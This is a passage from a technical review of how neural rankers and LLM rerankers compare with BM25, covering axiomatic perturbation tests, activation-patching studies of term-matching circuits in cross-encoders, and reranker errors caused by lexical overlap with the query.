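The apparent exception is that all but one of the rankers favour longer passages when overlap is equal. Overlap is the fraction of a passage's words that are query words, so the longer passage contains more of them, which mostly explains the result. At an overlap of one tenth, an 80-word passage has eight query words and a 40-word passage has four. In the 2020 version, the tests for length and for total query-word count at equal overlap use the same 3,963 pairs and give identical scores. They therefore can't separate a preference for length from a preference for more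 query words, but given the other length results, the query words are the more likely cause.

### Why the axiom tests came out near chance

Câmara and Hauff's DistilBERT ranker followed the term frequency axiom in 61% of cases. On ABNIRML's scale that is 0.61 − 0.39 = +0.22, whereas BERT scored +0.54 for passages of equal length. Several differences between the studies could account for the gap. DistilBERT is smaller than BERT, and Câmara and Hauff tested it on long web documents, which differ from one another in more ways than MS MARCO's short passages do. MacAvaney and colleagues also required the two passages to have the same length, not just a similar one. BERT's training on MS MARCO may also have raised its score, which was +0.39 for the same test on ANTIQUE.

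The threshold probably explains less of the gap than one might expect. ABNIRML counts a near-tie as 0, but near-ties that fell either way equally often would average 0 even without a threshold. The threshold makes a big difference only when small score differences all point in the same direction, as those from BM25's length penalties do.

DistilBERT nearly always scored a document lower when its text was duplicated, yet BERT tends to give a higher score to the longer of two passages with the same overlap. These results also seem to conflict, but real passages rarely get longer through word-for-word repetition, so DistilBERT may have been responding to the repetition rather than the length.

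### Shuffled words

BM25 ignores word order, so shuffling a passage leaves its score unchanged. Shuffling usually lowers the scores BERT and T5 give. In the 2020 version, T5 scored −0.72, and the effect on BERT was much stronger for relevant passages (−0.66) than for the others (−0.28). Most of the effect comes from word order within sentences. Shuffling words only within sentences gave −0.34 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, nearly as much as shuffling the whole passage, while rearranging whole sentences had a much smaller effect.

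A BERT ranker can outperform BM25 without information about word order, so these results don't show that neural rankers do better because they understand sentence structure. In *The Role of Complex NLP in Transformers for Text Ranking?*, Rau and Kamps (2022) changed the training as well as the test. An ordinary BERT cross-encoder had an nDCG@10 of 0.69, against 0.48 for BM25. When they shuffled the words of the queries and passages only at test time, BERT fell to 0.52. But a BERT ranker trained on shuffled text reached 0.67 on shuffled text, and one with no information about word positions reached 0.66.

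BERT therefore uses word order when it is available but hardly needs it to rank well. Much of the fall to 0.52 must come from giving the model a kind of text it never saw in training, and the same is probably true of ABNIRML's shuffling scores. Robertson and Zaragoza suspected that scrambled documents could often still be judged for relevance, and this holds up well, at least for BERT on MS MARCO. Rau and Kamps suggest that BERT's advantage over BM25 comes from richer representations of word meaning and from how the network relates query words to passage words.

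The source of the sensitivity to word order is less clear. SBERT also started from a model trained on ordinary text but scores only −0.06 for shuffled passages, so MacAvaney and colleagues infer that relevance training creates the sensitivity. However, Rau and Kamps found that rearranging the words changed BERT's internal representation less after relevance training than before it, which suggests that this training reduces the sensitivity.

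### Replaced and added text

In their most extreme edit, which appears only in the 2020 version, MacAvaney and colleagues replaced the passage with the query. BM25 should favour this edit because the new passage contains every query word and almost nothing else. With queries of 7.5 words, passages averaging 73 words, and the constants used earlier, each query word would get a multiplier of about 1.58, compared with 1.00 for one occurrence in a passage of average length.

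BM25 and BERT preferred the bare query almost every time (+0.99 and +0.98). BERT's preference was almost as strong when the deleted passage had been relevant (+0.96). T5's preference was weaker, at +0.67 overall and +0.27 for relevant passages. MacAvaney and colleagues note that someone looking for a particular page by its title may want an exact match. But a person with a question gains nothing from seeing it repeated, so for them the preference is a shortcut in both BERT and BM25.

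The result for an added sentence is different. The researchers took a sentence from a passage that assessors had judged non-relevant to the query and put it at the end of another passage. This edit can raise the BM25 score only if the sentence contains query words; otherwise the extra length lowers it. Such sentences could easily contain query words because, as Tamber and Lin (2025) point out in *Illusions of Relevance*, earlier searches for the same query had retrieved the passages they came from.

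The 2020 version breaks the results down by the relevance of the original passage:

| Original passage | BM25 | BERT | T5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-relevant or merely on topic | +0.06 | +0.29 | +0.51 |
| Relevant or highly relevant | −0.18 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| All passages | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.43 |

For relevant passages, the edit lowers BM25's score more often than it raises it. These passages usually contain the query words already, so saturation limits what another occurrence can add, while the length penalty still applies. BERT and T5 scores tend to rise instead, which wouldn't happen if these rankers had merely learned to imitate BM25. A general preference for long text can't explain the rise either, because they showed almost none in the matched pairs. This therefore looks like a new weakness rather than one inherited from BM25. A publisher who adds an irrelevant sentence to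 a good passage will usually lose a little under BM25 but may gain under a neural ranker. MacAvaney and colleagues don't identify the cause.

Two results call for caution about calling the weakness new. On ANTIQUE, BM25 also gained from the added sentence (+0.25), and by more than BERT did (+0.08), so query words in the sentence may explain much of the effect there. The weakness is new compared with BM25, but it isn't limited to neural rankers. LightGBM, an older learned model that combines hand-made features, also gained from the sentence, even on relevant passages (+0.15).

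The added sentence may also matter less at the top of a ranking. When Tamber and Lin put random sentences at the start of top-ranked passages, rerankers seldom placed the edited passage first, though they often kept it in the top five.

Some additions lower a passage's score under neural rankers. When MacAvaney and colleagues added machine-written questions that the passage might answer, its BM25 score usually rose (+0.34), while its scores from BERT (−0.22) and both T5 rankers (−0.54 and −0.60) usually fell. Stuffing a page with likely queries would therefore work better under BM25 than under these rankers.

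Chance in training affects the results for edited documents more than those for matched pairs. MacAvaney and colleagues trained five BERT rankers that differed only in their random starting points. The rankers' scores had an average standard deviation of about 0.04 on the matched pairs and 0.11 on the edits. In the worst case, removing punctuation and common words, one ranker scored −0.33 and another +0.31. A single BERT ranker's +0.26 for the added sentence would therefore be weak evidence on its own. It is more convincing because ColBERT (+0.33), ANCE (+0.39) and both T5 rankers also had positive scores.

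### Paraphrases, summaries and facts

The borrowed datasets show that neural rankers also respond to wording that has nothing to do with the query. MacAvaney and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and used a phrase that appeared in both as the query. In 82% of pairs, BERT's scores for the two sentences differed by more than the typical gap between neighbouring search results. BM25's did so in 60%, largely because the sentences differed in length. These differences may be small, but they are enough to reorder results with close scores.

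Rankers showed no consistent length preference in tests with news summaries. With an article's headline as the query, BERT ranked the summary higher than the full text for BBC articles (+0.49) and CNN articles (+0.16) but not for Daily Mail articles (−0.26). T5-large ranked the full text higher by a wide margin for CNN and Daily Mail articles. The summaries differ in style and in how many of the headline's words they repeat, so these pairs vary in much more than length. BERT's CNN result also varied across training runs, from −0.42 to +0.15.

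In one test, the researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one of the same type and number of words, such as another person's name. BM25 showed no preference and BERT almost none, but T5-large preferred the correct version, with scores between +0.14 for people and +0.38 for organizations. No surface feature in this study would explain that preference. T5-large had presumably learned some of these facts during pretraining.

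### Comparing BERT's and BM25's rankings

Another way to check whether BERT inherited BM25's mistakes is to examine BERT's own. Rau and Kamps compared complete rankings and traced where BM25 had ranked each document in BERT's top ten. Of these documents, 41% came from ranks 11 to 100, 19% from ranks 101 to 500 and 6% from below rank 500. Many of these promotions were correct, since 60% of the highly relevant documents in BERT's top ten had been outside BM25's top ten.

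About three-quarters of the non-relevant documents in BERT's top ten had been outside BM25's top ten, including 28% from below rank 100. So although BERT removes many of BM25's mistakes, most of the mistakes in its own top ten are new.

Rau and Kamps also tried to isolate exact word matching by replacing words in BERT's input with a mask token, a placeholder used in the model's original training.

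| Text shown to the ranker | nDCG@10 |
| --- | --- |
| BERT, full passage | 0.69 |
| BERT, query words hidden | 0.50 |
| BERT, all other words hidden | 0.32 |
| BM25, full passage | 0.50 |

Rau and Kamps found that BERT ranked documents much worse than BM25 when only the query words in them were visible, and concluded that BERT doesn't make enough use of exact matches. With the query words hidden, BERT did as well as BM25 does with the full text, so the surrounding words provide much of the evidence of relevance.

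Neither masked condition isolates the effect of hiding words, though. Rau and Kamps didn't retrain BERT on masked passages, so some of the loss may come from unfamiliar input, as with shuffled text. BERT's original training also largely involved guessing masked words from context, so it may have recovered some of the hidden query words. Because the researchers masked only query words in that condition, the masks still showed where the matches were and preserved information about term frequency, whether or not BERT used it.

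### Later tests on LLM rerankers

The studies from 2025 and 2026 that most resemble ABNIRML each cover a small part of what it did. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* gave three LLMs sets of eight news articles to rank, each set on one subject, with the first sentence of an editor's summary as the query. The share of the query's words that appeared in the LLMs' top three articles was 5 to 9 percentage points lower than for BM25's top three, but 6 to 10 points higher than for a random selection. LLM rerankers thus still tend to choose texts that share words with the query, but relevance alone could explain this, as it could ABNIRML's result for term frequency.

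A second experiment in the same paper shows that one ranker's results may reveal little about another ranker. On 123 queries with 100 passages each, 69% of a small cross-encoder's top three passages and 74% of GPT-5.4-mini's were relevant, but the two top threes typically shared only about one passage. Both models could share a general preference for query words and still respond differently to a particular edit.

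Length can strongly affect some LLM rerankers. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) collected over 4,000 cases in which the correct document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. RankGPT with GPT-4 ranked the correct document above the long one in 67% of them. Another method, ICR, scores documents using a language model's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others. With Llama 3.1 8B, ICR favoured the correct document in only 31% of cases. This rose to 59% after a calibration step that subtracts the score each document gets for a meaningless query. The documents and the language model were the same in both runs, so a large part of the error came from a score that the long documents received regardless of the query.

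## How term matching is computed inside a neural ranker

Adding a query word to a document often raises the score a neural ranker gives it. Comparing scores can't show how the network produces the increase, so researchers have changed values inside a ranker while it scores a document. In one small cross-encoder, they traced a computation that resembles BM25. Thirteen components match query words to document words, the model's word vectors supply something like IDF, and four components near the output combine the results. A simple formula made from these parts predicts the model's scores fairly well, but it ranks documents worse than the model does. Two other cross-encoders also match identical words before they match words in context, but the three models differ in how they turn matches into a score.

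### Attention heads and patching

BERT and the LLMs behind newer rerankers are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. The heads and the feed-forward network add their outputs to the token's existing vector, so later layers can use anything that earlier layers added.

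For each token *i*, a head gives every token *j* a score *s<sub>ij</sub>* and turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m}\exp(s_{im})}$$

The weights for token *i* sum to 1. The head mixes information from all the tokens in these proportions and adds the mixture to token *i*'s vector. If *a<sub>ij</sub>* is high, researchers say that token *i* attends to token *j*. They number heads by layer and then by position within the layer, counting from zero, so head 4.9 is the tenth head in the fifth layer.

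An attention head that consistently links identical words could be counting matches, but finding one doesn't show that it affects the ranking, because later layers might not use the information it moves. Probes have the same weakness. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the number of query words in a document, from a network's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information, but the ranker may not use it.

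Activation patching tests whether it does. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, adapted the method to rankers, using pairs of documents that fit the term frequency axiom. For the query "average snowfall nyc", one document says how much snow New York gets and ends with the filler word "a". The other is identical except that it ends with "snowfall". The filler keeps the two lengths equal. The procedure takes three runs:

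1. Score the document that ends in "a". This is the baseline.
2. Score the document that ends in "snowfall", and save the output of every head.
3. Score the baseline document again, but replace one head's output with the one saved in step 2, and let the rest of the network continue from there.

The result is the share of the score increase that the replaced output brings about:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{S_{\text{patched}}-S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{added word}}-S_{\text{baseline}}}$$

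Suppose the baseline scores 10.0, the document with the extra "snowfall" scores 11.0, and the patched run scores 10.6. The effect is then 0.6. An effect of 0 means the head's output made no difference, and 1 means it was enough to produce the whole increase.

This is causal evidence because the text is the same in steps 1 and 3 and the researcher has changed only one output, so any change in the score must come from that output. A probe doesn't change the network's computation, so it can't show that an output affects the score.

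Activation patching doesn't show which route the information took. A patched head may change the score directly or by changing the heads in later layers. Path patching isolates the direct connection between a sending component and a receiving one, and needs four runs:

1. Run the baseline document and save all the outputs.
2. Run the document with the added word and save all the outputs.
3. Run the baseline with the sender's output from step 2. Hold everything else at its values from step 1, except the receiver, which the network recomputes.
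4. Run the baseline once more with the receiver's new value, and measure the change in score.

No other component could change in response to the sender in step 3, so the receiver's new value reflects only the sender's direct effect on it. Researchers start with the final score as the receiver and find the heads that affect it directly. They then treat those heads as receivers and work back towards the input.

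### Term frequency in an embedding model

Chen and colleagues applied activation patching to TAS-B, an embedding model with six layers of twelve heads. They added a query word to the top 100 documents for each of about 6,800 MS MARCO queries, then kept the 100 queries whose scores changed most. This selection makes a mechanism easier to find, but means the results don't show how much an added word matters for a typical query.

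Four of the 72 heads (0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8) were responsible for the effect. Patching in all four raised the baseline score at least as much as adding the extra word had, and disabling them made the rankings significantly worse. In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the added word attended mostly to other occurrences of the same word. Heads 2.3 and 3.8 didn't show this pattern, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads combine the repetition signal with information from the rest of the document.

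TAS-B, like other embedding models, processes a document without the query, so its early heads must respond to repeated words before the model has any information about the search.

The four heads had a large effect on the top tenth of documents for each query and almost none on the bottom tenth. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads amplify existing signs of relevance and can't create them. That may be right, but the effect is measured as a share of the score increase from the added word. The word may therefore have raised the scores of the bottom documents too, with these heads contributing little to the increase.

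For *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025), van Marken and Petcu reran the experiments and found that the original code had put the filler word in the wrong place. After they corrected this, heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 still carried the term frequency signal, again mainly in the top documents, but head 3.8 no longer did. More of the signal also came from the added word itself and less from its earlier occurrences.

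The main finding thus held, but when van Marken and Petcu put the extra word at the start of the document instead of the end, the same three heads had a negative effect. The word was the same in both cases, so the effect of these heads must also depend on the word's position.

Chen and colleagues also tried the opposite edit, replacing every occurrence of a query word with filler, and found no important heads. Van Marken and Petcu counted replacements in only 1,029 documents, about a tenth of the total, and left the test out. Most of the pairs were therefore two identical texts, so the result now carries little weight.

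In their extension, they tested for saturation by appending a query word to each document between one and ten times, then measuring the effect of one more copy. The extra copy lowered the score in about 8% of pairs when one had already been added, and in 39% when ten had. BM25's score never falls in this situation as long as the word's IDF is positive.

Van Marken and Petcu removed the pairs in which the score fell, then found four heads whose effects grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. They took this as evidence that TAS-B follows the axiom of diminishing gains. The evidence is thin because the curves cover only the first five repetition counts and each effect is a share of a score difference that shrinks as copies are added. The falling scores are a clearer result, but van Marken and Petcu point out that pages ending in a string of identical words are probably unlike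 anything in the training data, so the 39% may not apply to natural repetition.

### A BM25-like circuit in a cross-encoder

A cross-encoder takes the query and document as a single input, so its attention heads can match query words to document words directly. In *Pathway to Relevance* (the published version of *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*), Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) used path patching to trace this matching in MiniLM, a small twelve-layer cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO.

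They started from 10,000 query–document pairs and edited the documents to isolate one signal at a time. In their example, the document says that Quebec is a small city in Canada. Appending "Quebec" adds an exact match, and appending "Toronto" adds a related word. To test saturation, they wrote sentences that began with a pronoun, then replaced the pronouns with the query word one sentence at a time. To test length, they appended up to five unrelated sentences.

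The parts they found correspond to BM25 as follows:

| Part of the cross-encoder | What it does | Counterpart in BM25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 matching heads in layers 0 to 8 | Link query tokens to identical or similar document tokens | Term frequency, with saturation and length effects |
| One direction of the embedding matrix | Holds a number for each token that tracks its rarity | IDF |
| Heads 8.10 and 9.11 | Spread information about the rarest query words to the other query words | None |
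| Heads 10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10 | Collect the matches from the query tokens for the final score | The sum over query words |

#### Matching heads

In the matching heads, attention rises with similarity. The correlation between a pair of tokens' attention weight and their similarity in meaning averaged 0.50 in these heads and 0.13 in the others. Lu and colleagues therefore treat the attention that a query token *q<sub>i</sub>* gives to the whole document as a soft term frequency:

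$$m_h(q_i,d)=\sum_{j\in d}a^{h}_{ij}$$

An exact match adds a lot to this sum, a related word adds less, and an unrelated word adds little.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the ranker depends on these thirteen heads by replacing the heads' outputs with average values. The mean score fell from 5.15 to −4.39 for documents with an extra query word and from −2.00 to −4.61 for documents with an extra related word. The two groups started far apart, so the sizes of the drops aren't comparable, but both ended at about the same low level. Disabling any thirteen heads might impair the ranker, so the result is persuasive mainly because path patching had already singled these out.

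The matching heads also showed saturation. The first occurrence of a query word drew a sharp increase in attention, and further occurrences added little. Some of this may follow from how attention works, whatever the model has learned. Suppose that a query token gives each of *f* copies of a word the same weight *w* before the weights are scaled to sum to 1, and that all the other tokens together have weight *R*. The copies' combined share of the attention is then

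$$\frac{fw}{fw+R}=\frac{f}{f+R/w}$$

If each copy of a query term has attention weight *w* before normalization and the other tokens have total weight *R*, then *n* copies together get *n*/(*n* + *R*/*w*) of the attention. BM25's term frequency fraction has the same form, with *k*<sub>1</sub> times the length correction in place of *R*/*w*. If *w* is 20 and *R* is 60, one copy gets 25% of the attention, two get 40% and three get 50%. A longer document has more tokens, which raises *R*, and if *R* doubles to 120, one copy gets 14%. Real copies won't have exactly equal weights because their contexts differ, but an attention head could show both saturation and a length effect without having learned either one separately.

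The evidence on length is inconsistent. In the preprint, Lu and colleagues report that adding off-topic sentences increased the matching heads' attention to document tokens, even though the relevance score fell. In the published version, they report that attention decreased as off-topic text accumulated, which is the direction the algebra predicts for a matched word.

The falling score also seems to conflict with ABNIRML, where adding a non-relevant sentence tended to raise BERT's score. This may be because ABNIRML's sentences came from search results for the same query, whereas Lu and colleagues took theirs from passages for unrelated queries.

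#### Word rarity

The embedding matrix holds a starting vector for every token in the model's vocabulary, before any context affects it. Lu and colleagues split this matrix into a sum of simpler ones, ordered by size, using singular value decomposition:

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The largest component of the decomposition gives each token a number. Across the vocabulary, these numbers have a correlation of −0.71 with IDF in MS MARCO, so the component accounts for about half the variation in IDF. The minus sign is arbitrary, because the decomposition could equally well have produced the same numbers with their signs reversed. The ranker may have inherited this information from BERT-style pretraining, since earlier research had found traces of IDF in BERT's embeddings.

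To test whether the ranker uses these numbers, Lu and colleagues changed them. For the query "computer science department number", they created one document that just repeated "computer" and another that repeated "science". The score of the "computer" document usually rose when they edited the number for "computer" to imply a higher IDF, and usually fell when they lowered the implied IDF. At some edit sizes the trend reversed slightly.

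The edit shows that this direction affects the score, which the correlation alone could not show. But the direction may not act purely as a weight on matches, because changing a word's starting vector could also affect how well the word matches. The test documents were also very different from real pages. Lu and colleagues suggest that such edits could one day correct a ranker's behaviour.

#### Combining the signals

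Path patching identified four heads in layer 10, the second to last, as the main direct route from word matches to the score. In these heads, the marker at the start of the input attends to the query tokens, which by then carry information about their matches in the document. Head 10.1 focuses on the rarest query words, 10.4 and 10.7 on words with medium to high IDF, and 10.10 on the most common words. If the model gives more weight to the output of 10.1 than to the output of 10.10, matches on rare words will count for more, as in BM25.

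Heads 8.10 and 9.11 come just before them and have no equivalent in BM25. In both heads, all the query tokens attend mainly to the one or two rarest words in the query. BM25 scores each query word separately, but in this ranker a match on "snowfall" can affect the representation of "average".

If this account is right, a simple formula made from the same parts should reproduce the ranker's scores. Lu and colleagues used linear regression to fit

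$$\hat S(q,d)=c+\sum_i\left(\alpha_i r_i+\beta_i m_i+\gamma_i r_i m_i\right)$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the rarity value of query token *i*, with its sign reversed so that rarer words get higher values, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is a weighted sum of its soft term frequencies from the thirteen heads. The product *r<sub>i</sub>m<sub>i</sub>* corresponds to BM25's multiplication of IDF by term frequency. They tested the formula on about 278,000 query–document pairs from twelve datasets, with a separate fit for each query length and BM25's top ten documents as candidates.

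| Measure | Cross-encoder | Reconstruction | BM25 | Random inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median correlation with the cross-encoder's scores | – | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Median rank correlation with the cross-encoder | – | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Median nDCG@10 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Mean nDCG@10 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

A correlation of 0.84 is high for such a simple formula, and means the reconstruction accounts for about 71% of the variation in the ranker's scores. But the comparison with BM25 favors the reconstruction, because Lu and colleagues fitted it to the cross-encoder's scores and gave it inputs from inside the cross-encoder, while BM25 had neither advantage. The formula also includes rarity and matching as separate terms, so a good fit doesn't establish that the ranker multiplies them.

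The nDCG results are weaker. The reconstruction reached 88% of the cross-encoder's mean nDCG@10, but random inputs reached 69%, because any order of ten candidates puts some relevant documents near the top. Relative to that random baseline, the reconstruction recovers only about 63% of the cross-encoder's advantage. BM25 did at least as well as the cross-encoder on these candidates, so the test provides little evidence about why cross-encoders outperform BM25 elsewhere.

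Lu and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. They studied a single small model and left its feed-forward networks for later work. The linear formula can't capture non-linear computation or knowledge from pretraining. Their results also don't show that the ranker resembles BM25 more closely than it resembles other older formulas that combine term frequency with rarity.

### What shared heads mean for synonyms and repeated words

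Exact matches and related words affect the score through almost the same heads. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 across the model's heads between the direct effects of adding an exact match and those of adding a related word. The exact match had the larger effect. A related word therefore seems to work like a weaker occurrence of the query word, which would explain how a neural ranker can connect a query for "computer" with a document about a "PC".

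The mechanism may also count the wrong words as matches. "Toronto" is close to "Quebec" in meaning because both are Canadian places, but a page about Toronto is little use to someone searching for Quebec. If attention rises with similarity, the matching heads can't distinguish a synonym from another member of the same category. When Lu and colleagues traced three of the most important matching heads back to their inputs, most of the information came straight from the embedding matrix and very little from earlier layers. These heads therefore compare words with little of the context that could help separate the two cases, so later layers would have to filter out the false matches.

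The findings imply that a publisher who repeats a word gains most from the first occurrence and progressively less from later ones, much as with BM25. Related words may also bring diminishing gains, because they draw on the same attention. If a query contained both "computer" and "PC", a page that already used "computer" several times could add "PC" and get full credit for it under BM25. In the cross-encoder, "PC" would compete with "computer" for each query token's attention. Lu and colleagues didn't test such combinations.

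Word matching is also hard to remove because the ranker uses the same heads to recognise synonyms. Disabling them to stop the ranker from rewarding repeated query words would remove much of that ability too.

### How far the pattern extends

The circuit in MiniLM may not exist in other models, because heads in the same positions can do different jobs. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, compared MiniLM with two versions of Nogueira and Cho's BERT cross-encoder. MonoBERT-base has 12 layers, like MiniLM, while MonoBERT-large has 24 layers and about ten times as many parameters as MiniLM. They used queries from four years of a shared test based on MS MARCO, plus six datasets from other domains, such as finance and biomedicine.

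Patching takes a lot of compute at this scale, so Vast and colleagues mainly used methods that need less. They estimated each head's importance from how small changes in its attention weights affect the score. They also compared the attention between query and document tokens for relevant and non-relevant passages, and checked whether the heads that reacted most were linking identical tokens.

All three models had heads that matched identical words. They also had heads, generally in later layers, that matched different words after the surrounding text had shaped their vectors. In MiniLM, heads 4.9 and 7.9 mostly linked identical tokens, while head 9.2 linked different ones. The corresponding heads in MonoBERT-large were 11.13 and 15.13 for identical tokens and 15.9 and 17.9 for different ones, so both kinds of matching occurred in layer 15.

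For MiniLM, the results agree closely with those of the patching study, which used a quite different method. Eight of the ten most important heads were among the thirteen matching heads that Lu and colleagues had found. The model has 144 heads, so ten chosen at random would include about one of the thirteen on average.

Blocking attention provides further evidence for the order of the stages. When Vast and colleagues stopped document tokens from attending to one another in only the early layers, the rankings hardly changed. Extending the block to the middle layers made the rankings worse, which suggests that the models can match some words before taking context into account but need context for later matches.

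It is less clear how matching information passes between query and document. In *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2025) blocked attention in one direction at a time in a MonoBERT model. Its nDCG@10 fell from 0.81 to 0.79 when document tokens could not attend to the query, and to 0.80 when query tokens could not attend to the document. Neither drop was significant. The model may be able to pass the same matching information in either direction, in which case blocking one direction at a time would underestimate the importance of both.

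The models differ more in how they use the matches. MiniLM processes the evidence within the query and document tokens, then moves it to the opening marker in the last few layers. MonoBERT-large moves evidence to the marker after less processing and refines it there over several layers. MonoBERT-base does some of both. Applying an account of MiniLM's final scoring heads to MonoBERT-large therefore requires new experiments.

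MiniLM, MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large also differ in how well their matching heads separate relevant passages from passages that merely share words with the query. When Vast and colleagues compared relevant passages with random ones, two heads stood out in each model. They then replaced the random passages with non-relevant ones that a search engine had retrieved for the same query. The leading heads in MiniLM and MonoBERT-base still responded more to the relevant passages, though by a smaller margin, while those in MonoBERT-large no longer stood out. The main matching heads in MonoBERT-large, the largest of the three models, were therefore the worst at making this distinction. Vast and colleagues attribute this to the model's simpler training objective, not its size.

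MiniLM may also score passages partly by detecting signs that they are not relevant. Some of its heads link query and document more strongly when the passage is non-relevant. In another test, Vast and colleagues cut the opening marker off from the rest of the text and varied how much the marker attended to itself. MiniLM's estimated probability of relevance rose with this self-attention (a correlation of 0.92), even though the document had nothing to do with the query. The model seems to treat a passage as relevant unless it detects evidence to the contrary, whereas BM25 starts at zero and adds points for matches. The self-attention result comes from a single query and document in a highly artificial condition.

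The reconstruction of MiniLM's scores can't show which description is better, because a linear formula with a constant term fits both equally well. For a given query, a ranker that adds a point for every query word it finds puts documents in the same order as one that starts from the maximum score and subtracts a point for every query word it doesn't find.

All three cross-encoders are small compared with current LLM rerankers. In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) examined RankLLaMA, a reranker with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Its developers adapted it from the Llama 2 language model using LoRA, which trains small additions to a network and leaves the original parameters fixed. Perlman and colleagues could therefore compare attention before and after relevance training, and switch off the additions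 in selected layers.

Relevance training generally reduced attention between identical words, especially from layer 11 on. It increased attention to rarer words in layers 8 to 19 and attention from document to query in layers 8 to 22. Keeping the trained attention only in the middle layers, roughly 10 to 18, recovered more than half of the gain in ranking quality, as long as every layer kept its trained feed-forward network.

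The LLM may still be matching words despite the drop in same-word attention, because the measure also counts every token that attends to itself and repeats within the document. When Perlman and colleagues counted only document tokens that attend to the same word in the query, this attention grew most in the layers where training helped most, with a correlation of 0.92. The "rare" category covers nearly everything except the 180 or so most common words, so the result for rare words may mostly reflect a shift away from words like "the" and "of".

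These correlations come from overlapping groups of six layers, so neighbouring data points are far from independent. Each query also had one relevant passage and up to 99 random ones, so shared words alone would often identify the relevant passage. Perlman and colleagues describe their account as correlational. It is consistent with an LLM reranker that relies on rare words shared by query and document, but showing that it does would take patching experiments like those researchers have so far run on much smaller rankers.

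## Word overlap as a source of error in rerankers and LLM relevance judges

Word overlap with the query helps a ranker find relevant passages, but it causes errors when an irrelevant passage shares more words with the query than the relevant one does. In a 2025 comparison of six rerankers, accuracy fell sharply in such cases. LLMs that grade passages in place of human assessors can make a similar mistake. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 gave its top grade to about a quarter of nonsense passages with the query pasted into them. Newer models vary widely in how often they make this error, and some small ones mostly avoid it. Engineers now train rerankers on LLM grades, so the rerankers could learn the same bias toward query words.

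### When the wrong passage matches better

Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (later published as *Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled by Lexical Similarities*), compared six rerankers with BM25 on three datasets:

- **Natural Questions (NQ)** has 3,759 questions that people typed into a search engine. The candidates for each question are passages from one Wikipedia page, and one of them contains the answer.
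- **LitQA2** has 124 biomedical questions, each with an average of 145 passages from a scientific article. Again, one passage is correct.
- **DRUID** has 875 claims that fact-checkers had investigated, each with two to five passages from the web. A passage is correct if it contains enough information to support or refute the claim.

One claim in DRUID is that WikiLeaks has published the first list of people holding black money in Swiss banks. A correct passage states that WikiLeaks never published such a list. A wrong passage is a single line pointing to an attached list of black money holders. It repeats several of the claim's words but offers no evidence for or against the claim.

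The table gives the share of queries for which each ranker put a correct passage first. The fifth column counts BM25's preferred passages as the correct ones, so it measures agreement with BM25. In the last column, the query is a question that names who made the claim and asks whether it is accurate, instead of the bare claim.

| Ranker | NQ | LitQA2 | DRUID | DRUID, agreement with BM25 | DRUID, claim as a question |
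| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.66 | – | 0.68 |
| Cohere | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| BGE | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Jina turbo | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Jina base | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

On NQ, every reranker beat BM25, and GPT-4o nearly doubled its accuracy. On DRUID, BM25 was right for 66% of the claims and the two best rerankers for 73%. With the bare claim as the query, all six rerankers agreed with BM25 more often than with the correct labels. (The GPT models' poor results on LitQA2 probably have another cause, since they had to rank its long lists of passages in overlapping windows.)

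To find out where the rerankers went wrong, Hagström and colleagues measured how well BM25 separates correct passages from wrong ones. For a query *q*, the separation is the best BM25 score among the correct passages minus the best among the wrong ones:

$$D(q)=\max_{p\ \text{correct}}\text{BM25}(q,p)-\max_{p\ \text{wrong}}\text{BM25}(q,p)$$

The separation for a claim is the BM25 score of its highest-scoring correct passage minus that of its highest-scoring wrong passage. A negative value means that BM25 ranks a wrong passage first. For example, if the correct passages score 6.2 and 4.1 and the wrong ones score 7.5 and 3.0, the separation is 6.2 − 7.5 = −1.3. The separation was below −0.5 for a fifth of the DRUID claims.

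| Ranker on DRUID | Separation below −0.5 | All other claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Cohere | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Jina turbo | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Jina base | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| BGE | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.82 |

BM25 scores zero by definition, but the rerankers' low scores need another explanation. Each claim has at most five passages, at least one of them correct, so random guessing would be right at least 20% of the time. Three of the six rerankers did worse than that, so something about the wrong passages led the rerankers to score them higher. These passages all have high BM25 scores.

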